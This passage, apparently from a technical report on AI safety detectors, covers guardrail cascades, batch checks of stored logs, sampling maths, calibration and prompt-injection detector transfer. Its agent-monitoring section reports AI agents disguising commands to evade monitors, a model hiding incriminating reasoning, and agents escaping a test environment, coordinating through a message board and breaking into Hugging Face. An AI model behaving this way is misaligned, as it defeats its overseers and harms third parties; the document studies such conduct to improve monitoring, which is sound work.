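| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and LightGBM | 889 (28%) | 3 of 100 | 0.435 |
| All three stages | 1,286 (40%) | 7 of 100 | 0.573 |
| Mamba on every prompt | About 3,116 (97.5%) | About 42 of 100 | 0.981 |

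The first two stages missed 2,307 attacks, or 72% of the total. Majhi and colleagues say that LightGBM cleared all of these with high confidence, but Mamba later caught 397 of them, so LightGBM's confidence in clearing those must have been low. The other 1,910, or 60% of all attacks, got through the whole cascade. LightGBM probably cleared most of these without a second check, although Mamba may have checked some and missed them.

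LightGBM is confident because it gives almost no weight to words that never appeared in its training data. An attack phrased in new words therefore provides little evidence of harm and gets a low score, instead of one near 0.5, which would have triggered an escalation.

Mamba's F1 of 0.981 in the GPU stage is slightly below the 0.985 that a detector would score by flagging everything, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. Mamba wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. It may also have trained on the five held-out collections, since the paper doesn't make clear that they were left out and the same version of Mamba was tested on familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Gemma, a larger model in the same comparison, improved from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data included those collections. The cascade clearly fails on new attacks, but it is less certain that Mamba can catch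 them.

### GuardChain's real savings

The team estimates that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80. For the unfamiliar test, where the cascade escalated 20.3% of prompts, it puts the average at $3.58, or 1.9 times less than Mamba alone. That figure appears to charge each prompt only for the stage that settled it:

0.797 × 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 ≈ $3.59.

But the escalated prompts went through LightGBM as well, so the correct calculation is

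2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 ≈ $4.15,

and the saving is a factor of 1.6.

The cascade also takes longer than Mamba alone. On familiar prompts it averaged 32.8 milliseconds, compared with 24.3 for Mamba, because LightGBM takes about twice as long as Mamba to check a single prompt.

LightGBM was an odd choice for saving money, since it costs 41% as much as the model whose use it is meant to reduce. The team also tested a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that costs $0.17 per million prompts and had nearly the same F1 on familiar attacks, at 0.964. Using it as the first stage would bring the average cost to about $1.55 per million prompts, assuming the same 20.3% escalation rate. However, it would not fix the main weakness, because it was just as poor at recognising unfamiliar attacks.

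### Catching more of what the first stage misses

The simplest remedy is to tune the first stage for recall. Anthropic set the first threshold of its two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own testers. A lower threshold escalates more traffic, but this adds little computation when the second stage is light. If Anthropic's production system escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, its overhead would rise from about 1% to about 2%. By contrast, in the example with the reasoning guard, doubling the escalation rate from 5% to 10% would add another 20% to the computation.

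Human attacks on Anthropic's systems suggest that a two-stage cascade can work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports five high-risk weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. These testers could attack either stage, so they should have found any serious gap in the first. But the cascade also had a newer second-stage model, which may have made up for some losses at the first stage. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

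Lowering the threshold helps only with attacks that score close to it. When Majhi and colleagues widened GuardChain's escalation band from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, F1 on unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573. On disguised prompts, widening the band from the narrowest setting to 0.15–0.85 raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.65, but it also raised the escalation rate from 3.6% to 34.4%. The classifier in this experiment had probably not trained on disguised text, since the team reports a far higher F1 for such prompts elsewhere in the paper.

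The team also trained a small program to decide which prompts to escalate. It worked well on familiar prompts, but it escalated only 0.4% of disguised ones and did worse on them than a fixed band. It had learned from familiar text that LightGBM's confident verdicts were reliable. The paper suggests a separate warning sign, such as the share of words unknown to the first stage. An operator could escalate any prompt with many unknown words, whatever its score. This addresses the cause of GuardChain's misses, but it wouldn't catch an attack written in familiar words.

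Another option is random escalation, which also sends a small random share of the cleared exchanges to the second stage. Suppose the example service has 100 harmful exchanges a day, and the first stage escalates 5.5% of all traffic, including 90 of the harmful exchanges. That leaves ten harmful exchanges among the 9.45 million cleared ones. Escalating 1% of the cleared exchanges would add 94,500 checks a day, raise the cost of the second stage by about 17%, and find one of the missed harmful exchanges about every ten days. If the second stage wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the extra checks would also produce about 470 false flags over those ten days.

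Random escalation is a poor way to stop rare attacks, but it can reveal that the first stage has stopped working. If a new jailbreak spreads and 10,000 harmful exchanges a day get past the first stage, a random 1% sample sent to the second stage will contain about 100 of them. As long as the second stage recognises the attack, the operator will see a clear rise in flags on the first day.

Sending a random 1% of the requests that the first stage clears to the second stage also makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. If someone sends 100 harmful requests and the first stage clears them all, the chance that the second stage checks at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. This helps if a single confirmed flag leads the operator to review the whole account, but it won't stop someone who needs only one answer.

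## What can periodic checks of stored logs find that live checks miss?

A detector that checks stored logs can take minutes on one exchange because nobody is waiting for the result. It can also analyze exchanges together, such as everything one account did in a month or similar requests from thousands of accounts. A live guardrail usually has access to only the current conversation.

Logs also contain harms that are too rare to appear in testing. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that a harmful behaviour occurring once in a million answers will rarely appear before release but almost inevitably will afterwards. If test prompts provoke it no more often than ordinary prompts do, a 12,000-prompt test has about a 1.2% chance of finding it. A service with 10 million daily exchanges would produce it about ten times a day.

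A developer can estimate such rates before release by sampling from a less safe version of the model, in which the behaviour is common, and correcting for the difference. Pernice and Aranguri say their version needs 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also builds an unsafe model for this purpose. But the developer has to supply the prompts for these methods, while logs contain the prompts users wrote.

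### How batch evaluation works

In batch evaluation, a program runs detectors over stored exchanges on a schedule, for example every night.

1. Choose the logs. The program takes the exchanges that the live guardrail flagged or scored highly, and adds a random sample of the others.
2. Score them again. A slower detector, such as a 70-billion-parameter judge with a written policy, reads each exchange along with the rest of the conversation.
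3. Group the flags. The program converts each flagged exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and puts similar exchanges together. A language model then describes each group in a sentence.
4. Send some to people. Reviewers read a few exchanges from each group and decide whether they are harmful.
5. Use the results. The operator adjusts the live threshold, adds reviewed exchanges to the live detector's training data, and writes new test prompts based on the attacks that got through.

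If the program sorts the example service's 5,090 daily flags into 200 groups and reviewers read three exchanges from each, the review takes ten hours instead of 85. Some groups will be easy to judge, such as hundreds of students asking about the same chemistry homework. A group that looks harmless can still contain a harmful exchange, so one of the three should be the group's highest-scoring exchange.

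IBM has used feedback from live use in this way. When its implicit-hate detector raised too many false alarms in the prompt laboratory, Achintalwar and colleagues generated new training examples to correct it. They also tried letting the detector abstain when a text fitted both labels, which raised its F1 by 3% on the texts it still classified. The texts it abstains on are good candidates for human review.

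A live detector trained only on flagged exchanges will mostly learn to find what the detectors already find. The random sample in the first step corrects for this. The operator should also keep some of the reviewed exchanges out of training and use them to test whether the new version is better.

### Patterns across one account or many

Some abuse consists of steps that are harmless one at a time. For example, ten thousand automated clicks on an advertisement are probably fraud, even though each click is harmless by itself. In 2025 Anthropic described a way to find such patterns when models operate computers. A language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer reads the resulting overview of how someone is using the model.

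The two steps, called hierarchical summarisation, also make the text short enough to read. If an account has 500 interactions of 2,000 tokens each, the full record is a million tokens long. With 100 tokens per summary, the second step reads only 50,000. However, a first summary can leave out an important detail, and the second step cannot recover it.

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns across accounts. A language model extracts each conversation's topic, a program groups similar conversations, and a language model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Anthropic ran it on a million conversations. On invented conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

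In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts because they used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so even a perfect detector of harmful exchanges would have missed the network. Anthropic removed the accounts.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence can build up over many exchanges. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, and each of this person's questions is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. One such question is almost worthless as evidence. If the questions were independent, 30 of them would give a ratio of

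1.5³⁰ ≈ 192,000,

and the account would then be an attacker's with a probability of about 66%. In reality the questions aren't independent. A chemist's questions may all look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason, so the true probability would be much lower. A reviewer would still have good reason to read that account's history.

### Mistakes by the live guardrail

A slow detector can check both what the live guardrail refused and what it let through. The refusals are easier to check because there are few of them, and checking them shows which harmless subjects the guardrail blocks.

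When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the verdicts of its existing classifiers, it found that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests. They had also wrongly flagged conversations about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons and job seekers who pasted in their own CVs. An operator can turn each of these groups into training examples, so the groups are more useful than an overall error rate alone.

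Harmful exchanges that got past the guardrail are much harder to find because the example service has only about ten a day among nearly 10 million others.

### Slow drift

Drift is a gradual change in users' requests, the model's answers or the detector's accuracy. Suppose the number of flags in the example service rises by 1% a day. The first rise, from about 5,090 to 5,141, is only 51 flags, which is within the normal random variation of about 71. After 30 days the number is nearly 6,900, an increase of 35%. An operator who compares each day only with the day before may never notice, so the comparison needs a fixed baseline from weeks or months ago.

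Suppose the operator does notice. It can find the cause with two fixed sets of text:

- It runs the current detector over a set of old exchanges. If the scores have changed, the detector is different, perhaps after an update.
- It sends a set of old prompts to the current model. If the detector flags more of the new answers, the model has changed.

If both results are the same as before, the users are probably asking for different things. Achintalwar and colleagues suggest that an organisation set limits in advance and take corrective action when a model's scores move outside them.

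The severity of flagged behaviour can change while the number of flags stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. For the report, OpenAI reviewed the stored reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

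### How many exchanges are enough?

If a share p of exchanges is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p when the sample contains no harm:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If an operator checks 10,000 random exchanges and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, according to the statistical rule of three. In the example service, that would mean 3,000 harmful exchanges a day.

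The same formula gives the sample size for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 exchanges,

n ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000.

Measuring the rate of harmful exchanges takes a much larger sample. A random sample of 300,000 exchanges contains three harmful ones on average, and the relative standard error of a count of k is about 1 / √k, or 58% for a count of three. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 harmful exchanges, which means sampling about 9.6 million exchanges, or nearly a full day of traffic.

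These formulas assume that the detector makes no mistakes, so the operator also has to correct for its errors, as in a benchmark. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a slow detector would flag 150 harmless exchanges in the sample of 300,000, along with the three harmful ones. People would have to read all 153, which would take about two and a half hours.

### Checking where harm is likely

The operator can choose a better sample by using the scores the live detector has already given every exchange. Suppose 100,000 of the day's 10 million exchanges have high live scores, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 9.9 million contain the remaining 20.

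The operator has enough money to check 300,000 exchanges. It checks all 100,000 with high scores and a random 200,000 of the rest. Each exchange in the second group stands for 9,900,000 / 200,000 = 49.5 exchanges, so

estimated total = harmful found in the high group + 49.5 × harmful found in the low group.

| Plan | Exchanges checked | Harmful ones found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
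|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300,000 | 3 | 57 |
| All high scores, random sample of the rest | 300,000 | 80 | 31 |

Both plans give the right total of 100 on average. A plain random sample would need about 930,000 exchanges to be as accurate as the second plan, so using the live scores cuts the number of exchanges to check by a factor of three. The second plan also finds about 27 times as many cases.

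Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low group. The sample from this group has a two-thirds chance of containing no harmful exchanges. In that case the estimate is 80, but by the rule of three the low group could still contain up to about 150 more. An operator who skipped the low scores would never learn about any harmful exchanges there.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists several methods for dividing a fixed checking budget, including Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of what is being measured. Here it would assign about 50,000 checks to the high group and 250,000 to the low one. The standard error would fall only from 31 to 29, and the operator would find half as many harmful exchanges, so checking every high score is the better choice for most operators.

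The saving depends on the live detector's accuracy. If a new jailbreak evades it completely, all 100 harmful exchanges may get low scores. The standard error then rises to 70, worse than with a plain random sample. The estimate is still right on average, because every exchange had some chance of being checked.

The slow detector may also be less reliable on one group than on another, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates separately for each group. In tests on toxic comments and other labelled text, the estimates were close to the true rates. OpenAI's related tool, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

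### What the checks cost

If a 70-billion-parameter judge needs two seconds of GPU time per exchange, checking 300,000 exchanges takes 167 GPU-hours and costs $500 at $3 per hour. Checking the whole day's traffic would take about 5,600 GPU-hours and cost nearly $17,000.

An operator that uses a hosted model to check stored logs can save money by accepting a delay. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced batch services that charged half the price of live calls and returned results within 24 hours.

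Work without a deadline is cheaper partly because a GPU uses less energy per token when it handles many requests together. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa increased the number of users on one GPU from 1 to 16, the energy per token fell from 994 to 347 millijoules. Batching makes requests take longer, but that doesn't matter in a nightly run. The operator can also schedule the run for hours when its GPUs would otherwise be idle.

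### Monitoring what agents do

An agent's log contains its answers, its commands and often its reasoning. By early 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to read nearly all the work of its internal coding agents. OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the complete records of an agent's steps on a task, in the first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. No conversation triggered the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

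If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 7 million for trajectories that the monitor would place at the highest level. This bound does not cover scheming that the monitor would fail to recognise. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice. If there were only ten reports, for example, the monitor could still miss up to 26% of such cases.

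OpenAI expanded this monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had previously focused on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, probes read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the whole sequence of actions and reasoning.

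OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a monitor as large as the watched model would add about 100% if it read everything once. The 20% figure is therefore consistent with a monitor of that size reading a fifth of the traffic, or a smaller one reading more. This overhead is also about 20 times that of Anthropic's live guardrail, which looks for a much narrower set of harms in much shorter texts.

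When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended the monitoring to all customer traffic in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says only that this comes "with significant compute cost". It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks.

Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to detect. The same overview says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that Astra respects security limits better than Sol, so the improvement is probably real. But the number of flags is weak evidence of how much behaviour improved,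 because the two models aren't equally easy to monitor.

### What happens during the delay

A check of stored logs can't prevent the harm it finds. If a check runs at regular intervals,

average delay = interval / 2 + scoring time + review time.

If a nightly run takes two hours and a reviewer reads the results six hours later, the delay between an exchange and its review is 20 hours on average and 32 at most. Sampling adds to the delay. If the operator checks a random 1% of exchanges, a user who sends five harmful ones a day will continue for 20 days on average before one of them is checked.

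An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how long the delay can be. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, without the safeguards that customers' models have. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for material that would help them with the test. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates.

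| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a request for a file on an internal software server; other agents later use the server as a message board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline |
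| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. But it had received a warning two weeks before the break-in, so more frequent checks alone would not have solved the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff who responded on 27 June had already traced the activity to agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop.

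When staff dealt with the outage on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other employees had noticed it weeks earlier. A program that grouped flags by server might have shown both warnings to the same person.

On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This means some false alarms will interrupt expensive work.

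The 30 minutes start when the monitor finds the activity, which may be some time after it began. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The number of signs makes this plausible, but OpenAI already knew how the incident unfolded when it made the claim. In another account of the incident, OpenAI calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A nightly check is far too slow for that, but it may be fast enough to find a spam network that operates for months.

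### Private conversations and missing logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and family quarrels, so storing conversations and letting employees read them creates a privacy risk. Clio reduces this risk by showing analysts summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic tells the model that writes the summaries to leave out private details, and drops groups too small to keep individuals anonymous.

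This works well for measuring trends, but a reviewer has to read the original text before deciding whether to suspend an account. An operator can limit the intrusion by letting reviewers open a conversation only after a detector has flagged it, and by recording who opened it and why. The random sample from the low-scoring group is harder to justify on privacy grounds, because nearly everything in it is harmless. The operator can screen that sample with a language model first, so that people read only what the model flags.

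Some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping their prompts or answers. The provider can still run a live guardrail on this traffic and store the scores without the text. Daily counts of high scores would reveal a sudden change, but the provider could not check later whether a particular flag was right. A customer that keeps its own logs can run its own batch evaluation.

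These gaps also limit the sampling formulas. If the provider stores 70% of its traffic and finds no harm in a random sample of it, the bound of 3 / n applies only to that 70%. The other 30% may be quite different, especially if an attacker chose an account because its logs aren't stored.

Deleting old logs protects users, but it hides patterns that develop slowly. The agents' message board at OpenAI began 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept such records for only 30 days, it would have deleted the first message a month before the break-in.

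## Does a detector that works at one stage work at another?

Moving a detector to a new stage changes how much harm its mistakes cause and the kind of text it scores. Choosing a new threshold can account for the change in harm. The change in text is harder to deal with because it can make the scores themselves wrong.

### One detector, three thresholds

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful, a false positive costs F and a miss costs M. Flagging the text costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the text is harmless. Leaving it alone costs p × M on average. Flagging is therefore better when

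(1 − p) × F < p × M, or p > F / (F + M).

The costs below are invented, for one hate detector in three places.

| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a document from training data | $0.01 | $0.19 | 0.05 |
| Blocking a live answer | $2.00 | $3.00 | 0.40 |
| Sending a logged exchange to a reviewer | $0.50 | $49.50 | 0.01 |

A miss in the logs costs so much because the exchange might have exposed an account that had sent hundreds of others like it.

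IBM's hate detector gave a score of 0.3588 to the sentence that called some people "very bad". If that score were a true probability, the developer should drop the sentence from the training data, but show it to a live user and send it to a reviewer. With a single threshold of 0.5, the sentence would stay in the training data and be shown to the user, but it wouldn't be sent to a reviewer.

One stage can also need two thresholds. If wrongly suspending an account is 99 times as bad as missing an abusive one, automatic suspension needs a threshold of 0.99, while 0.01 is enough to ask for a review.

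The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse one kind of error must be than the other to justify a given threshold. O'Brien and colleagues dropped documents that scored above 0.0105, which makes sense if letting one dangerous document through is as bad as losing about 94 harmless ones.

### A score of 0.99 can mean 0.1%

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 40% of the texts scored 0.40 really are harmful. A detector can be well calibrated at one stage and badly calibrated at another just because harm is rarer there. If harmful texts and harmless texts each look the same in both places, the correction is

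new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds),

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on examples of which half were harmful, and it gives a text 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1.

| Where the text comes from | Base rate | True probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration examples | 50% | 99% |
| Hostile test prompts | 20% | 96% |
| A web corpus | 1% | 50% |
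| The example service's live traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The original score would have to be about 0.99998 to reach the live threshold of 0.40 in the last row. Few detectors are accurate to that many decimal places. Operators often avoid the problem by choosing a threshold based on the detector's results on ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did for its probes.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

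Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. An evaluator groups verdicts by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps. If a detector gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and 80 are correct, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models were generally overconfident. Even WildGuard, one of the better ones, had an average error above 10 percentage points, and the error varied widely between datasets.

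Newer guards have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and predict a label, but LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and tests which label, "safe" or "unsafe", better helps it fill the gaps. Because it has to account for the whole text, one alarming phrase should have less influence.

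A detector that ranks prompts well can still classify them poorly at a given threshold. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was 68.9, compared with LLaDA-Guard's 77.6. On BeaverTails, a set of model answers, Qwen3Guard had the higher F1 at the same threshold, 86.6 against 82.2. An operator who had tested Qwen3Guard only on BeaverTails would have had no reason to change the threshold.

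A common fix is temperature scaling, which *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found effective for guard models. The developer divides every logit by a constant T before converting it to a probability, and picks the T that best fits a labelled sample. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 98% to 88%.

Temperature scaling works only if a detector's scores contain enough detail. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that gives a score without writing out any reasoning. Scaling its scores with a single temperature cut its calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 points. The paper also tested a guard that reasons before it gives a score, and 99.8% of that guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Temperature scaling can't fix this,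 because it can't separate texts that have the same score. The paper tested only one reasoning guard, so others may behave differently.

### IBM's detectors on unfamiliar text

Correcting for the base rate accounts only for a change in the amount of harm, but the text usually changes between stages too. IBM's small detectors, trained mostly on short texts written by people, did badly on long model answers. Achintalwar and colleagues also found that many of the detectors were overconfident on unfamiliar styles of writing, usually too sure that the text was harmful.

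They measured this by running the implicit-hate detector on about 5,000 harmless texts, which they describe as similar to news headlines. The detector flagged 85% of them. When the team added texts from the same source to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 5%. The real improvement may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives a rate of 32% for a detector whose training data also included that source.

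Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the false positive rate from 85% to 22% without retraining. If the 85% came from the usual threshold of 0.5, nearly two-thirds of these harmless texts scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so the threshold caused much of the problem. The team doesn't report how much hateful text the higher threshold would miss.

Averaging the scores of five copies of the detector, each trained from a different random start, lowered the rate further to 10%. It also cut the calibration error from 11 points to 4. The five copies take five times as much computation as one.

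Overconfidence does the most damage when a second detector depends on the first. GuardChain's first stage, for example, confidently cleared new attacks that it should have passed to the second. A good test score doesn't show that a detector will work on real text if the test text is very different, as Anthropic found when its best-scoring judge made a training-data filter worse.

### Letting the detector abstain

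Conformal prediction lets a detector return a set of labels instead of one. For a hate detector, it works as follows.

1. The developer runs the detector on labelled texts that it did not train on. For each text, the developer records how badly the correct label fits, for example as one minus the probability the detector gave it.
2. The developer finds a cutoff that 90% of these numbers fall below, with a small adjustment for sample size.
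3. For a new text, the program keeps every label that fits at least that well.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the program keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.3. A text with a 90% probability of hate gets the single label "hate". A text with a 60% probability of hate gets both labels, so the detector abstains.

This guarantees that about 90% of the sets contain the correct label, as long as the new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones. IBM used a more elaborate version on about 4,000 test texts, and 90.4% of the sets contained the correct label. The detector abstained on 38% of the texts. On the rest, the results improved as follows.

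| | All texts, no abstention | Texts it still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 85% |
| Precision | 66% | 74% |
| Recall | 68% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The 3% gain in F1 came entirely from precision. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. The 38% of sets with both labels count as successes, and the detector was right on only 85% of the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers a system keeps, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

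By a calculation from IBM's rounded figures, the detector flagged about a third of the hateful text, missed a sixth and abstained on half. Its usefulness at each stage depends on what can be done with the texts it leaves undecided, which were 38% of all texts in the test. A data filter can drop them. A live guardrail would have to send them to a stronger detector, and 38% is about seven times the escalation rate of Anthropic's production cascade. In a log of 10 million exchanges, 38% would be 3.8 million, too many for reviewers to read. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer abstentions, because about a third of the text in this test was hateful.

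Abstention doesn't remove the need to recalibrate at each stage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method to decide when a model should answer, but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee when the text changes.

### Prompt injection at low false positive rates

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested how well detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections carry over to new collections of prompts. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections, then measured recall on four test sets at a 1% false positive rate. The detectors included one that used only word frequencies and two neural networks similar to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

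| Test set | Recall, word frequencies | Recall, RoBERTa | Recall, DeBERTa | AUROC, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 28% | 55% | 74% | 0.99 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 11% | 44% | 34% | 0.85 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 23% | 11% | 35% | 0.88 |
| A standard injection benchmark | 4% | 10% | 10% | 0.82 |

DeBERTa caught only one attack in ten on the last set, despite its respectable AUROC. No detector was best everywhere. LLM Guard, a ready-made detector that the team did not retrain, caught a third of the attacks on the standard benchmark at a 5% false positive rate, but almost none when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words.

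Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, although they did not measure it. Poor calibration could explain why a threshold chosen on one set worked badly on another, but not why recall is low in this table. Recall is low here because the detectors gave too many harmless prompts higher scores than the attacks, and rescaling the scores would change neither that order nor the recall.

An operator might do worse than the table implies, because the team set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate separately on each test set, while an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. A 1% false-positive rate would also mean 100,000 false flags a day in the example service. The results on familiar prompts are less precise than the others because that test set had only 40 harmless prompts.

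### Languages and dialects

A detector can fail in a new language even when the stage stays the same. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller guard's false positive rate is 68.5% for Indic languages, about three times its rate for English.

The harm from a detector's false positives depends on the stage where it is used. If a detector wrongly flagged 68.5% of ordinary Hindi text, using it to filter training data would remove most of the harmless Hindi, and the model might never learn Hindi well. In a test before release, it would make a safe model look dangerous in Hindi. Used as a reward during alignment, it would train the model to avoid normal Hindi answers. As a live guardrail, it would block about two out of three reasonable Hindi requests.

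Multilingual tests may miss some of these failures. PolyGuardPrompts, which HaloGuard's developers used as an outside check, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages, but they are translated from English data. Translations are unlikely to contain many local slurs or the mix of languages many people write in. They are better for finding a detector's bias against a script than for testing whether it catches harm that exists only in one culture.

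Because collecting labelled examples in every language would take a lot of work, *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a guard on translations into 13 of them. The guard has no labelled training examples in the other 87, so an operator would need to test it in each language their users write in. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 11 existing guards, measures both recall and false positives. Both are necessary because a guard that flagged everything in an unfamiliar script would have perfect recall.

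The best-known evidence on dialects comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019), which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Current guard models may do better, but an average score for "English" won't show it.

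### Who decides what counts as harm?

More training examples won't fix a detector if people disagree about the labels. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that such disagreement is unavoidable for social harms, and give their stigma detector as an example. Stigma exists only where a group regards some trait as undesirable, so the same remark can be stigmatising in one community and not in another. People who live with a stigma may also talk about it in words that would be offensive from an outsider.

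The team had almost no labelled data on stigma, so they gave a language model stigmas from a psychology study and a few example sentences, asked it to write more, and labelled the results by hand. One of the sentences was "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." The sentence doesn't make clear who "us" is, which values the speaker means or why they said it, so the person labelling it has to guess, and the detector learns from that guess.

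Reusing the detector applies that guess at every stage. If the label is wrong, the data filter removes similar sentences, the reward discourages the model from writing them, the test counts them as violations and the guardrail blocks them. The developer's own figures won't reveal the mistake, because the same detector produced all of them. Achintalwar and colleagues recommend narrower detectors for particular communities, annotators from different backgrounds, and records of where the annotators disagreed.

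The main reply is that somebody has to decide what is allowed, and a written policy with a version number at least lets other people see and correct that decision. If users object to a rule, the operator can change it, run the new version on old exchanges and count how many verdicts change. A guard that reads the policy each time needs no new labels for this. *UniGuard* (2026) includes two benchmarks that test whether a guard can apply policies it was not trained on.

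The sentence about values is a good test of both arguments. Suppose version 1 of a policy flags any negative generalisation about people from other countries, while version 2 flags one only if the speaker endorses it to demean or exclude people.

| Context | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord gives it as a reason to reject foreign tenants | Flag | Flag |
| An employee heard it at work and asks how to respond | Flag | Allow |
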